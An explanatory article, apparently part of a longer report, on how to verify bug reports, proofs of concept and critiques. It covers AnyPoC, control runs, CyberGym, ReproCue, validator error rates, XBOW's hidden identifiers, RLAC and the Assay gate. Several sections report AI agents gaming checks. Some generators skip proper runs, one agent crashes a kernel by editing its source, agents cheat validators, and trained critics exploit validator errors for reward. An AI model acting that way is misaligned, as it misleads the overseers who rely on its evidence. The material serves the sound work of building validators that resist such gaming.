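Every vulnerability in PoC-Gym was real, so the study can't show what a model does when the claim is false. Zhao and colleagues tested this with AnyPoC, a three-agent system that takes a bug report and either produces a PoC or rejects the report.

The analyser reads the report and the code to work out the claimed cause, the claimed consequence and what kind of evidence would show the fault. It can reject the report before anything runs. One report claimed that Wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, broke a rule of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. The analyser confirmed that Wasmtime does this, but it rejected the report after comparing two versions of Rust's documentation and finding that the rule had changed to allow such copies.

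If the report survives, the generator writes a PoC and debugs it until it triggers the fault. The system then gives the generator a second prompt to rerun the finished PoC and save the logs, because Zhao and colleagues had seen generators finish without running their PoCs properly. The generator may also give up if it judges the report false or the PoC impossible. The system collects notes on each project's tools and test formats, which later generators can consult.

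The checker receives the report, the PoC and the saved evidence, but not the generator's reasoning. It first writes down what it should observe if the fault is real, which makes it harder for an unrelated failure to count as proof. It then runs a copy of the PoC in a fresh workspace and looks for that signal in its own results. In one case, the claimed fault was that a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits, and the checker decided that a particular Undefined Behavior Sanitizer error would show it. The error did not appear under any of several settings, so the checker rejected the PoC. The checker also judges whether a real user or attacker could create the same situation.

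To test the system, Zhao and colleagues assembled 192 reports on seven large programs, including Chromium, Firefox and OpenSSL. Half came from a bug-finding model, which had written 1,214 reports by then. This half included all 48 of the model's true reports and 48 of its false ones. The other half were reports that people had submitted to the projects' public bug trackers, of which developers had confirmed 48 and rejected 48. Each agent had to produce a valid PoC for a report or state that this was impossible.

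Zhao and colleagues then inspected every PoC by hand. A valid one had to trigger the bug in the real program and show concrete evidence, such as a crash report or a difference between two runs, so no PoC for a false report could be valid. They rejected PoCs for reasons that cover most of the seven kinds, such as imitating the target or failing with an unrelated error, but they do not report how many PoCs failed for each reason.

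| Agent | False model-written reports rejected (of 48) | False human reports rejected (of 48) | True reports with a valid PoC (of 96) | True reports with an invalid PoC | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 | 3 | 43 | 51 | 2 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 42 | 40 | 62 | 6 | 28 |
| Codex | 6 | 8 | 47 | 40 | 9 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 45 | 47 | 61 | 2 | 33 |

Plain Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and plain Codex failed to reject 85%. The AnyPoC versions, which used the same models, rejected 85% and 96% respectively, at about twice the price per report. They also left far fewer PoCs for people to inspect. The plain agents' results on true reports were almost as worrying. More than half of the PoCs that Claude Code wrote for real bugs were invalid, so even a checker who knew the claim was true could not have relied on the test.

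The false model-written reports are a biased sample, however. Zhao and colleagues drew them at random from reports that AnyPoC had rejected during an earlier bug hunt, and confirmed by hand that they were false. The sample therefore contains none of the false reports that AnyPoC accepted in that hunt. The false reports from human users are a fairer test because AnyPoC was not used to select them. The version with Claude Code rejected 40 of those 48, and the version with Codex rejected 47. These figures are close to the results on the false model-written reports, so the biased selection does not seem to explain AnyPoC's advantage.

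The true model-written reports may have a similar bias. Zhao and colleagues had used AnyPoC to sort through the model's reports, so the ones they knew to be true were presumably ones it had accepted. The results fit this suspicion. On the human reports, which are the fairer half of the test, AnyPoC rejected about four in ten of the true ones (19 of 48 with Claude Code and 21 with Codex), compared with 9 and 12 of the true model-written reports.

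The human reports come from public bug trackers, and the agents had internet access, so an agent could in principle have looked up the developers' verdict. Two of the researchers read all the agents' transcripts and found no cheating, though they acknowledge that an agent could have hidden it in a complex script.

Most of AnyPoC's rejections did not depend on running anything. Averaged over the two versions, the analyser rejected 62.5 of the 96 false reports, the generator 18 and the checker 6.5. About 15.5 false reports therefore reached the checker, which missed 9 of them. The checker had the hardest job because these were the most convincing false reports, but independent re-execution on its own would probably have done much worse than the system's overall figures suggest.

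A similar system for experiments would lack some of this help. Zhao and colleagues gave the agents working copies of well-tested programs, and standard tools could detect many of the faults automatically. The checker of an experiment often has to work out for itself what the claimed fault would look like. In the data-overlap example, it could specify in advance that the shared items must be readable sentences from the team's own two files, which would expose a script that had matched 312 empty strings. It is much harder to specify such a check for a claim that a training method "does not generalise".

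### How asking for evidence can strengthen a false claim

Asking a critic for something runnable is useful only if true claims produce it more often than false ones. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{PoC})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{PoC})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{PoC} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{PoC} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The last fraction measures how much the arrival of a PoC should change the checker's confidence in a claim. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, plain Claude Code delivered a PoC for 94 of the 96 true reports and 92 of the 96 false ones, so the fraction is 1.02. A checker who had given a claim a 20% chance of being true should still give it about 20% after learning that a PoC exists. AnyPoC with Codex delivered PoCs for 63 true reports and 4 false ones, which would raise the 20% to about 80%. With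 Claude Code, AnyPoC delivered them for 68 and 14, which would raise it to about 55%. The biased samples probably make both AnyPoC figures somewhat too high.

A checker is likely to find a claim more convincing when it comes with an exploit that runs, even if the exploit never tests the claim. For example, the simulated exploit for plexus-archiver is meant to show that the library may write files outside the chosen folder. It includes a malicious archive, a script that runs without errors and a file in a place where it should not be, and the checker can confirm all three. The only false part is the unstated assumption that the library wrote the file, and the checker has to notice which extraction function the script calls to discover this.

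The request also changes what the critic looks for. A critic that only has to describe a fault can stop once it has a suspicion, but one that has to show a failure may keep trying until something fails. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of failing for some unrelated reason, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has probability $q = 0.1$ of failing for a reason unrelated to the claim, twenty attempts produce at least one such failure about 88% of the time. The critic may also find a relevant failure if the claim is true, but every failure it finds is irrelevant if the claim is false.

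A critic of an experiment can search through even more possible tests for one that fails. Suppose it only suspects that the team's test data overlaps with the training data. An exact comparison of the two files finds nothing, and neither does one that ignores capital letters and punctuation. The critic then compares only the first three words of each item, and 312 items (15.6%) match, many of them because they begin with "This is a". The script runs on the team's real files and gives the same result every time. The team could have settled the original suspicion with a quick comparison. Because the critic was asked for evidence, the team must now explain 312 matches produced by one line of the script that shortens the text.

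## How to show that a failure comes from the claimed fault

A failing test shows that something went wrong when the test ran. To connect the failure to the fault that the critic named, someone has to repair that fault, change nothing else, and run the test again as a control. The test should fail on the target and pass on the repaired version. Software researchers call such a test "fail-to-pass".

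### Four possible outcomes

| Target | Repaired version | What the two results support |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The claimed fault caused the failure, provided that the repair changed nothing else. |
| Fails | Fails | Something other than the claimed fault makes the test fail, or the repair is incomplete. |
| Passes | Passes | The test does not detect the claimed fault, so the claim remains open. |
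| Passes | Fails | The repair broke something, or the test demands the faulty behaviour. |

Most irrelevant failures fall in the second row. The plexus-utils exploit that only ran `touch` would create its file on the repaired library too, and any exploit that attacks its own imitation of the target would also still succeed.

But a control run shows only what caused a failure, not whether the cause is a fault. The internal function `mean_score` crashes on an empty list. If the repair adds a check for empty lists, the critic's test fails before the repair and passes after it, even though the crash could never have happened in use. Likewise, if a critic complains that a model gives two different answers to the same input, switching dropout off makes the answers agree, but such differences are normal when dropout is on.

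Chance can also produce the first row. A test that fails at random in half of its runs, whatever the version, will fail on the target and pass on the repaired version one time in four. Suppose the checker runs it three times on each version and insists on three failures followed by three passes. A random test then succeeds only once in 64 attempts:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

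The cleanest control runs use a repair that the target's own developers wrote. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 repaired vulnerabilities across 188 software projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds generated inputs to open-source programs and records the crashes. An agent receives the unrepaired code and a description of the vulnerability, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. CyberGym runs this input on builds from before and after the developers' patch. It counts the vulnerability as reproduced if the input triggers a crash report in the earlier build but not in the later one.

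The comparison works only if the two builds differ in little besides the repair. OSS-Fuzz updates its copies of the projects daily, so a crashing build and a clean one could differ by a whole day of changes. Wang and colleagues searched that day's changes for the first one that stopped the known input from causing a crash. They also discarded patches whose descriptions mentioned several repairs.

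Some inputs still crash the patched build. CyberGym counts these separately, as a second kind of success, because the crash may come from another vulnerability or from an incomplete patch. The best agent in the original tests, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced 11.9% of the vulnerabilities and crashed the patched build in another 2.2% of cases. Newer models have since surpassed these scores. Some of the agents' inputs even crashed the latest versions of the programs, and manual analysis of these crashes revealed 15 undisclosed vulnerabilities and two that developers had left unrepaired. A test that falls in the second row of the table can therefore reveal a real fault even though it doesn't support the critic's claim.

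### When nobody has repaired the fault

A new critique usually arrives before any repair exists. Developers write the repair after they accept the claim, so it isn't available for the control run that was supposed to help them decide.

An older version of the target can sometimes replace a repaired one. According to one Django bug report, developers could override a certain method in version 2.1 but not in version 2.2. A test that passes on 2.1 and fails on 2.2 would support the report, but the two releases differ in many ways, so the result would not show which change was responsible. In the data-overlap example, the critic might claim that last month's import added the 312 test items to the training data. The training file from before the import would then be a good control, because nobody wrote it with the critic's script in mind.

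Without an older version, the critic may offer to write the repair as well. The trouble is that it can fit the repair to its own test. An honest repair of the data overlap deletes the 312 shared items from the training file, after which the team trains the classifier again. The critic's assertion then passes. It also passes after this "repair":

```
train_items = [x + " " for x in train_items]
```

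Every training item now ends in an extra space, so the script no longer finds an exact match. The control run gives the ideal result, a failure followed by a pass, but the classifier still trains on the same 312 sentences.

The claim in that case was true, but a fitted repair can also support a false one. Suppose the 312 matches are only empty strings produced by the critic's faulty loader, and the critic "cleans" the training file by deleting the empty line they match. The test then passes, and the control run appears to confirm an overlap that never existed.

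The checker can catch both tricks by looking at what the repair changed. Fixing a real overlap of this size would normally remove hundreds of sentences from the training file, but one of these repairs deletes a blank line and the other deletes nothing. A second test, which the author of the repair has not seen, could also help by stripping spaces from both files and ignoring empty strings before comparing them. It would still find 312 matches after the extra-space repair, and in the empty-string case it would find none, even in the original files.

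None of this tests the critic's other claim, that the reported accuracy partly reflects memorisation. Suppose the classifier got 1,800 of the 2,000 test items right, including all 312 shared ones. Its accuracy on the remaining items is

$$\frac{1800 - 312}{2000 - 312} = \frac{1488}{1688} \approx 88.2\%,$$

compared with the reported 90%. This takes seconds to compute, but the shared items may simply have been easy. To find out, the team can train a new classifier without the 312 items and test it on them. If it still gets nearly all of them right, they were easy. If its accuracy on them drops to about 88%, memorisation is the better explanation. This is the proper control run for the claim, and it costs at least one full training run, or several if the results vary with the random seed.

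Another way to avoid a fitted repair is to have someone write the repair without seeing the test. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) does this with model-written patches. Its system, e-Otter++, writes ten candidate tests for a bug report. It also takes 40 patches that a separate program produced for the same report and keeps the five most frequent. It then keeps the tests that fail on the original code and pass on at least one patched version. It prefers tests that failed at an assertion to tests that crashed, because a crash is more likely to come from a broken test. If several remain, it picks the one that executes the most changed lines.

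Ahmed and Shinnar then checked the chosen tests against the developers' real repairs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 283 of 449 tests failed before the real repair and passed after it. Only 213 did when the system chose by executed lines alone, without the model-written patches. At least one of the ten candidates was right for 322 reports, so the system found a correct test for most of the reports that had one, even though the patches were imperfect. For the other 166 reports (37%), the chosen test did not fail before the real repair and pass after it. The tests and patches come from the same bug report, so a model that misreads the report can write a wrong test that passes with its own wrong patch.

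### Evidence about the cause without a repair

Other methods try to rule out irrelevant failures without a repaired version. Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *AssertFlip*, give a model a bug report and the suspicious code, and ask for a test that passes by expecting the faulty behaviour. If the test fails or crashes, the model uses the error message to revise it, up to ten times. A passing test shows that the imports and set-up work. The model then changes the expected result, and as little else as possible, so that the test fails now and should pass once someone repairs the bug. Finally, a model judges from the bug report and the new error message whether the reported bug caused the failure. If it decides that something else did, the system starts again with a new plan.

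Khatib and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 433 bug reports from SWT-Bench, and 189 of the resulting tests failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. Only 105 did so when they kept the rest of the system but asked for a failing test directly. Both versions produced about 330 tests, so inversion raised the success rate from 32% to 58%. A likely reason is that the model has to get everything right for a test to pass, whereas many mistakes unrelated to the bug can make a test fail.

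However, inversion does not check whether the target's behavior is actually wrong. The passing test only records that behavior, so if the behavior meets the requirements, the inverted test will still run without errors and fail on correct code. The data-overlap script has a related problem, because its passing version would assert that `len(shared) == 312`, which is also true when the loader produces 312 empty strings. A better passing test would assert that a particular sentence appears in both files.

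*Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) centers on the same check as the final step of AssertFlip, in which a model compares the failure with the report. The model first lists possible causes of the reported problem and writes a test for each. After every run, it classifies the result as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, and decides whether the reported problem explains it. If not, it revises the test, up to 20 times. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the system produced a fail-to-pass test for 84 of 276 reports, while the best earlier system tested did so for 60.

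A model can wrongly attribute a test's failure to the claimed fault even when its explanation sounds right. One report asked that a setting in Sphinx, a program for building documentation, also apply to a section called "Other parameters". The model's test failed, and the model called this a "direct match" because the feature was missing. But the test still failed after the developers added the feature.

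To measure how often such judgements go wrong, Ahmed and Shinnar gave GPT-4o tests with their error logs and asked whether each test failed for the reason given in the bug report. GPT-4o accepted 176 tests written by an earlier system, but 49 of them (28%) did not pass the control run with the real repair. It also rejected 128 of the 449 tests that the developers had written. The judgement is even harder for an executable critique, because the critic writes both the claim and the error message. For example, the message "312 test items also in training data" matches a claim of data contamination even if the items are empty strings.

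A record of which code ran is harder to explain away. PoC-Gym used one to identify exploits that never reached the vulnerability. Khatib and colleagues measured how many of the lines in the developers' repair were executed by tests from their tool, AssertFlip. The average was 78.4% for bugs that the tests reproduced and 26.1% for the others. The gap is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because they fit the reported overall figure of 49.1% only if the second one includes the 107 bugs for which AssertFlip delivered no test. If those count as zero, the 137 bad tests that it did deliver executed about 46% of the repaired lines on average. A test that never runs the suspect code therefore deserves suspicion, but many bad tests do run it.

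Before a repair exists, nobody knows for certain which lines matter, so the checker has to rely on the location that the critic names. For the data-overlap script, a useful record lists the files the script opened and, for each match, the line numbers in both files. If all 312 matches point to the same blank line in the training file, the checker will see the mistake at once.

The remaining method compares the target with an independent reference, such as someone else's solution to the same task. Yao and colleagues use witness tests, which must pass on a reference solution and fail on the audited submission. Their audit agent develops these tests on three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. A second agent then judges each test against the task description, not the reference. The system refuted 1,545 (34%) of 4,487 submissions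 that had passed all the official tests.

A reference gives weaker evidence than a repaired version because it differs from the target in many ways, any of which could explain the different result. The reference can also be wrong. If it doesn't meet a requirement, a valid test of that requirement will fail on it, and the audit will discard the test.

For critiques of experiments, the checker can sometimes make a reference in a few minutes. In the data-overlap example, the checker could replace the training file with sentences in another language, keep any blank lines and run the critic's script again. The script should find no shared items. If it still reports 312, the matches come from the script. The checker can then copy ten test items into the substitute file and see whether the script finds exactly ten. Neither test requires the checker to repair the team's data.

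### Any crash and the right crash

In *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how often a failure is the one the critic described. They took 100 recent reviews by Sashiko, an AI system maintained by Google that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel. Each review described a suspected bug in words, and their own system, ReproCue, tried to write a PoC for it. ReproCue had learned from replays of old kernel bugs which steps and settings tend to work in each part of the kernel. One of its agents writes the PoC, and another rebuilds the kernel or changes the virtual machine when the PoC needs it.

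Wu and colleagues counted a crash as a match only if its fault type and chain of function calls agreed with the review, and two of them independently assessed every case with a crash. They compared ReproCue with several alternatives, including SyzDirect and K-Repro. SyzDirect is a directed fuzzer, which generates many inputs and steers them towards a chosen place in the code, and it had 24 hours for each review. K-Repro is an earlier agent for reproducing kernel bugs, which they had to rebuild from its published description. All the systems in the table except SyzDirect used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

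| System | Crashes in 100 reviews | Crashes that matched the claim | Share that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReproCue | 52 | 49 | 94% |
| ReproCue with a single agent | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| SyzDirect | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| Claude Code | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| K-Repro | 13 | 10 | 77% |

SyzDirect caused more crashes than either Claude Code or K-Repro but demonstrated fewer of the claimed bugs. This is partly because it looks for a crash near a location and has no information about the mechanism that the review describes. The result for the single-agent version of ReproCue is more worrying, because that version had the same goal and tools as the full system. It produced four-fifths as many crashes but fewer than half as many matches to the claimed bugs. Claude Code caused eight of its 24 crashes by altering the kernel's source code, which can always produce a crash, or by using privileges that ordinary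 programs do not have.

A matching call chain does not replace a control run. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may accept a similar crash with another cause, or reject a valid PoC that reaches the bug by a different path. In its three mismatches, ReproCue had mistaken similar faults elsewhere in the code for the reviewed ones. Most of the matches have outside support, since kernel maintainers confirmed 34 of the 49. Because each review concerns a proposed change, the PoCs could also have been run on the kernel without that change. If a PoC still crashes the kernel, the change did not introduce the bug.

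The experiments also show that a missing failure proves little. On 100 known kernel bugs, ReproCue triggered the right fault for 64, a different fault for four and no crash for 32. Of the 100 reviews, 61 needed something other than the default set-up, such as another type of processor or more memory. When Wu and colleagues stopped ReproCue from changing the set-up, its matches fell from 49 to 11. A test that passes on the target may therefore have run in the wrong environment, so the checker should not treat the pass as refuting the critique.

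### Faults that no control run can settle

Sometimes people agree on what the target does but disagree about whether it is wrong. One task in the audit by Yao and colleagues asked for an option that writes output to a named file, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. It did not mention file names that contain a colon. A test with such a name passes on the reference solution and fails on many submissions, but that doesn't show whether the task required support for such names.

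In such cases, Yao and colleagues count a submission as wrong if it breaks a requirement that the task states, however many others break it too. If the task only implies the requirement and more than half of the models ignore it, they blame the task description. They admit that this rule is imperfect, because many models may ignore a clear requirement or misread it in the same way. A reduced version of their audit, which reuses tests across submissions, flagged 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark as underspecified. The full audit agreed with only 49% of the reduced version's refutations, even though both versions accept only tests that pass on the reference. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

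The data-overlap critique could run into the same dispute. Suppose the classifier sorts customers' questions, and customers keep asking the same ones. The team may have deliberately drawn its test items from real traffic, including repeats, to estimate how well the classifier will do in daily use. The team could then accept a control run showing that 312 items overlap and that accuracy is lower without them, but still reject the critique.

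Statistical flaws are difficult for another reason. Suppose a team reports that its new method scores 87.1% on 2,000 test items and the old one 86.5%, and a critic objects that the difference could be chance. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.871 \times 0.129}{2000} + \frac{0.865 \times 0.135}{2000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the reported gain of 0.6. (If both methods answered the same items, the error is usually smaller, and the critic should compare them item by item.) The critic can write a script that fails unless the gain exceeds two standard errors. But the threshold of two is a convention, and no line of code contains the fault. The natural repair is to collect more test items. If the gain then proves real, the script passes, yet the critic was still right that the original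 2,000 items were too few to show it.

Some statistical faults leave no trace in the target. If a team tried twenty versions of its method and reported only the best, the published code and data may contain no errors. The evidence would be in the records of the other nineteen, so a critic that sees only the final version has nothing it can run to show the fault.

Tests are even less able to settle objections to design choices. Suppose a critic objects that a team measures accuracy on data in which 95% of the items belong to one class. The critic can easily attach a script showing that a program which always predicts that class scores 95%, and that its score drops to 50% under a measure that weights both classes equally. Both results are genuine and relevant, and the team probably knew them in advance. Whether accuracy was the wrong measure depends on how badly a missed item of the rare class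 affects the people who will use the classifier, and the team has to find that out from them.

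## When critics satisfy the automatic validator instead of proving the fault

Few checkers have time to read every script and set up every control run. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Projects that receive this many reports usually put a validator between the critic and the checker. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes one such validator, an AI agent that sorts the reports for about $2 each and matches human decisions 85% of the time.

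That 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports were valid. If only 5% were, a program that rejected everything would match human judgments 95% of the time. The useful figures are how often a validator passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

### Why a small gap lets in many false claims

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, uses the example of a medical test to explain why a validator needs to be extremely accurate. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive then has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so even a small error rate can produce more false reports than real ones.

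For critiques, let $p$ be the share of claims that are true, $a$ the chance that a true claim passes the validator, and $b$ the chance that a false one does. Out of $N$ claims, $pN$ are true and $paN$ of those pass. The other $(1-p)N$ are false and $(1-p)bN$ of those pass. The share of accepted claims that are true is therefore

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose 5% of claims are true ($p = 0.05$), and the validator passes 70% of true claims ($a = 0.7$) and 10% of false ones ($b = 0.1$). Out of 1,000 claims, it passes 35 of the 50 true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 27% of the claims that reach the checker are true.

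If the critic can try again whenever the validator rejects its evidence, the chance of passing at least once in $k$ independent attempts rises from $a$ to $1-(1-a)^k$ for a true claim and from $b$ to $1-(1-b)^k$ for a false one.

| Attempts per claim | True claims accepted (of 50) | False claims accepted (of 950) | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 3 | 49 | 257 | 16% |
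| 5 | 50 | 389 | 11% |
| 10 | 50 | 619 | 7.5% |

Nearly all the true claims soon pass the validator, so further attempts mostly let through false ones. After ten attempts, the checker receives 669 critiques, up from 130 after one, and the share that are true is only slightly higher than the 5% among the original claims.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the share of accepted claims that are true. If the validator can wrongly accept only a fixed tenth of the false claims, retrying gets more true claims accepted but no more false ones, and the share rises to about 34%. But a critic that finds something the validator wrongly accepts may be able to reuse it for every other false claim, and the share then falls towards 5%.

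The share falls because the critic retries the same claim, and a new script doesn't make that claim any more likely to be true. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for systems that generate many answers to a question and submit one that a verifier accepted. There, the share does not fall as the system generates more answers, because each new answer has its own chance of being right. Likewise, the share stays at 27% if a critic drops a rejected claim and moves on to a new one.

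Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a similar effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They rejected 28% of the solutions that took the model two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Harder problems also take more attempts, so the rise isn't due to retrying alone. Two model judges rejected only 24.4% and 12.6% of the solutions that took five to eight attempts, so rechecking with a model instead of experts would have made the verifier look much better than it was.

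A harness can limit the number of attempts a critic submits to the checker, as well as report it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models the harms and benefits of repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier, and finds that the expected benefit peaks after very few attempts. If a false positive does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best number of attempts is zero.

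Another option is to keep a second validator that the critic cannot query. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and examines each claim once, after the critic has finished its ten attempts. It would pass about 35 of the 50 true claims and 62 of the 619 false ones, raising the share of true claims among those that pass from 7.5% to 36%. But if the critic learns the second validator's verdicts and may try again, it can search for an attempt that passes both validators.

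### XBOW's planted strings

Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, whose AI agents look for vulnerabilities in web applications. The agents have to supply evidence of each vulnerability, which non-AI code then checks. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* argues that validation has to happen outside the model, because a program can measure what happened instead of inferring what should happen, as a model does.

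One such check tests for SQL injection, a fault that lets an attacker's input run as a command in the target's database. The agent supplies two requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and the other five. The validator sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time, so a delay the agent made up would not pass.

An agent can fool itself even when it runs commands. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent seemed to have read the password file of the server it was attacking, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the one on its own machine. A validator that requires a request returning the server's password file is therefore fairly easy to satisfy by accident. XBOW could instead require a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. Such a script is harder to fake, which lowers $b$ in the formula, but some agents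 that have found a real fault will fail to write it, which lowers $a$.

Dolan-Gavitt also describes three mistakes in XBOW's validator for cross-site scripting, a fault that lets an attacker run code in the browsers of a site's visitors. The validator uses an automated browser to open an address the agent supplies, then checks for an agreed signal.

- The validator did not check the type of address, so it could accept one that produced the signal without any fault in the target.
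- XBOW had switched off the browser rule that isolates websites from one another, so the validator could no longer tell reliably which site was responsible for what it saw.
- The validator accepted a short, common message in the browser's log as proof, although a page could produce such a message by chance.

In each case, the validator tested for something easier to produce than a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt points out that cheating is easier than finding a new fault, so an agent that tries many things is likely to find a way to cheat first.

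XBOW's best defence is to hide a random identifier, before the attack, where an attacker should have no access, such as a file on the server, a database or a page for administrators. An agent that returns the identifier must have found it somewhere, because a standard identifier of this kind has 122 random bits and a guess succeeds about once in $5 \times 10^{36}$ tries. In PoC-Gym, by contrast, the marker that each exploit had to print was known in advance. A hidden identifier would also have exposed the quoting mistake, because the agent's own machine doesn't contain it.

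The false acceptance rate per attempt, $b$, matters a great deal when agents make many attempts. XBOW attacked thousands of publicly available applications, making 100 attempts on each one for every type of fault. If $b = 0.1$, a hundred independent attempts would almost always produce at least one false acceptance. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 1%, $b$ must be no more than about one in 10,000. A check for a random string easily meets this standard against guessing, but a check for a common log message might not.

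Returning a hidden string shows only that the agent reached the place where it was stored. Dolan-Gavitt advises changing default passwords before a test, because otherwise many agents get the string by logging in as the administrator. Some applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the server, so an agent can retrieve the string from them without exploiting a fault. The method also works only for faults that reveal information, so it can't confirm one that just makes a program crash or compute a wrong total.

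XBOW has a commercial interest in this account. It announced an automated testing service for sale (XBOW, 2025) and reported raising $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion (XBOW, 2026). The talk has "zero false positives" in its title, but its slides also list heuristic validators with somewhat higher false-positive rates. XBOW's agents did find real faults. The company had reported 174 vulnerabilities from the large test, and 22 had received official identifiers. Its success on HackerOne is weaker evidence that the validators work on their own. According to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard*, staff reviewed the findings before submitting them, as HackerOne's rules required.

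Planted strings can also help check experiments, though they prove less. In the data-overlap example, a validator could add the same random line to copies of the training and test files, then require the critic's script to report that line as shared. This would catch a script that only prints "312 test items also in training data", but not one with the faulty loader, which reads both files and would still count 312 empty strings as matches. For a claim that a method "does not generalise", the validator has no obvious place to plant a string.

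### Training a critic against a validator

XBOW's agents came across gaps while trying to solve a task. A training method can make a critic search for them more thoroughly, because whatever passes becomes more likely next time.

*RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, trains two models against each other. A generator writes a biography or a program. The critic names one error it expects, such as a false fact or an input on which the program fails, and an external validator checks only that point. If the validator confirms the error, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

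RLAC saves a lot of checking. For eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B, FactScore, a tool that compares facts with Wikipedia, rated 65.3% of the facts correct before training and 88.9% afterwards. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. For code, RLAC brought two versions of a small model to average benchmark scores of 53.2 and 56.6. Another method reached 52.3 and 55.9 but executed 7.86 million test cases during training, compared with 192,000 for RLAC. The gain in efficiency is therefore much clearer than the gain in quality.

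The biography result also has a weakness, because FactScore was both the validator during training and the measure of success afterwards. If FactScore consistently scores some kind of fact incorrectly, the generator could exploit the error and raise its final score.

To test how much the validator matters, the researchers replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B then scored 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% it had scored without any training. Consistent errors are worse than random ones, because a critic can learn to trigger them and earn a reward each time.

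RLAC's biography validator guards against one such error. Before it consults Wikipedia, it checks that the disputed fact appears in the sentence the critic cites. Without this check, a critic could attribute an absurd claim to the biography, and the validator would correctly find the claim false. The critic would then learn to object to claims that aren't in the biography.

The code validator is harder to protect. The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers had a model write some and kept those that did very well on the existing tests. The validator runs the critic's input through both the reference and the generator's program, and counts a difference in their outputs as an error. The critic doesn't supply the expected output, so it can't get that wrong. But if the reference contains a bug that the tests missed, the critic earns a reward for finding inputs that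 trigger it, even when the generator's program is correct. It may also earn a reward for an input that the problem rules out, since two correct programs can handle such an input differently. The researchers acknowledge that noise in the tests biases this validator.

How tempting a gap is depends on how well honest criticism pays. By round 16 of the biography experiment, the validator was finding about 60% of the disputed facts correct, so roughly 40% of the critic's objections succeeded. Suppose a critic's honest objections are right 40% of the time and the validator has the error rates used above. The average reward is then

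$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.34,$$

and training favours any trick that passes more than 34% of the time. If the generator improves until only 5% of honest objections are right, the average drops to 0.13, and a much less reliable trick is enough. The better the targets become, the more a critic gains from exploiting the validator.

Freezing the critic would stop it from learning tricks, but its tests would become less effective as the generator adapted. In the code experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the critic's habits. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A validator that never changes is vulnerable in a similar way, because the critic learns the validator's habits.

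### Fixed programs and model validators

A fixed program can't be swayed by a fluent explanation, and once someone closes a gap in it, the gap stays closed. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes such a program for coding agents. These agents claim that their work is sound, for instance that all tests pass, while critics claim to have found a fault, but both can cheat in many of the same ways.

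Assay ties each claim to a hash of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on. The claim expires if any of this changes. Before the project accepts a change, a gate that uses no model checks the evidence, including whether an independent reviewer has approved it. Tiwari and colleagues tested the gate with twelve scripted scenarios, and it accepted the three honest ones and rejected the nine adversarial ones. The counterparts for critics in the table are constructed examples.

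| Adversarial scenario | What blocked it | Counterpart for a critic |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Missing coverage | The critique has no script attached. |
| Evidence covers the edited part but not the code that depends on it | Missing coverage | The script tests one file, but the claim concerns the whole data set. |
| Evidence predates the edit | Expired hash | The failure comes from an old version of the target. |
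| The agent approves its own claim | Separate roles | The critic also acts as the validator. |
| Forged log entries | Invalid signature | The critic writes a log for a run that never happened. |
| Broken code, with a real test run on record | Error status of the run | The critic reports a failure, but the recorded run ended without one. |
| Fake test command | Implausible command | The "test" only prints an error message. |
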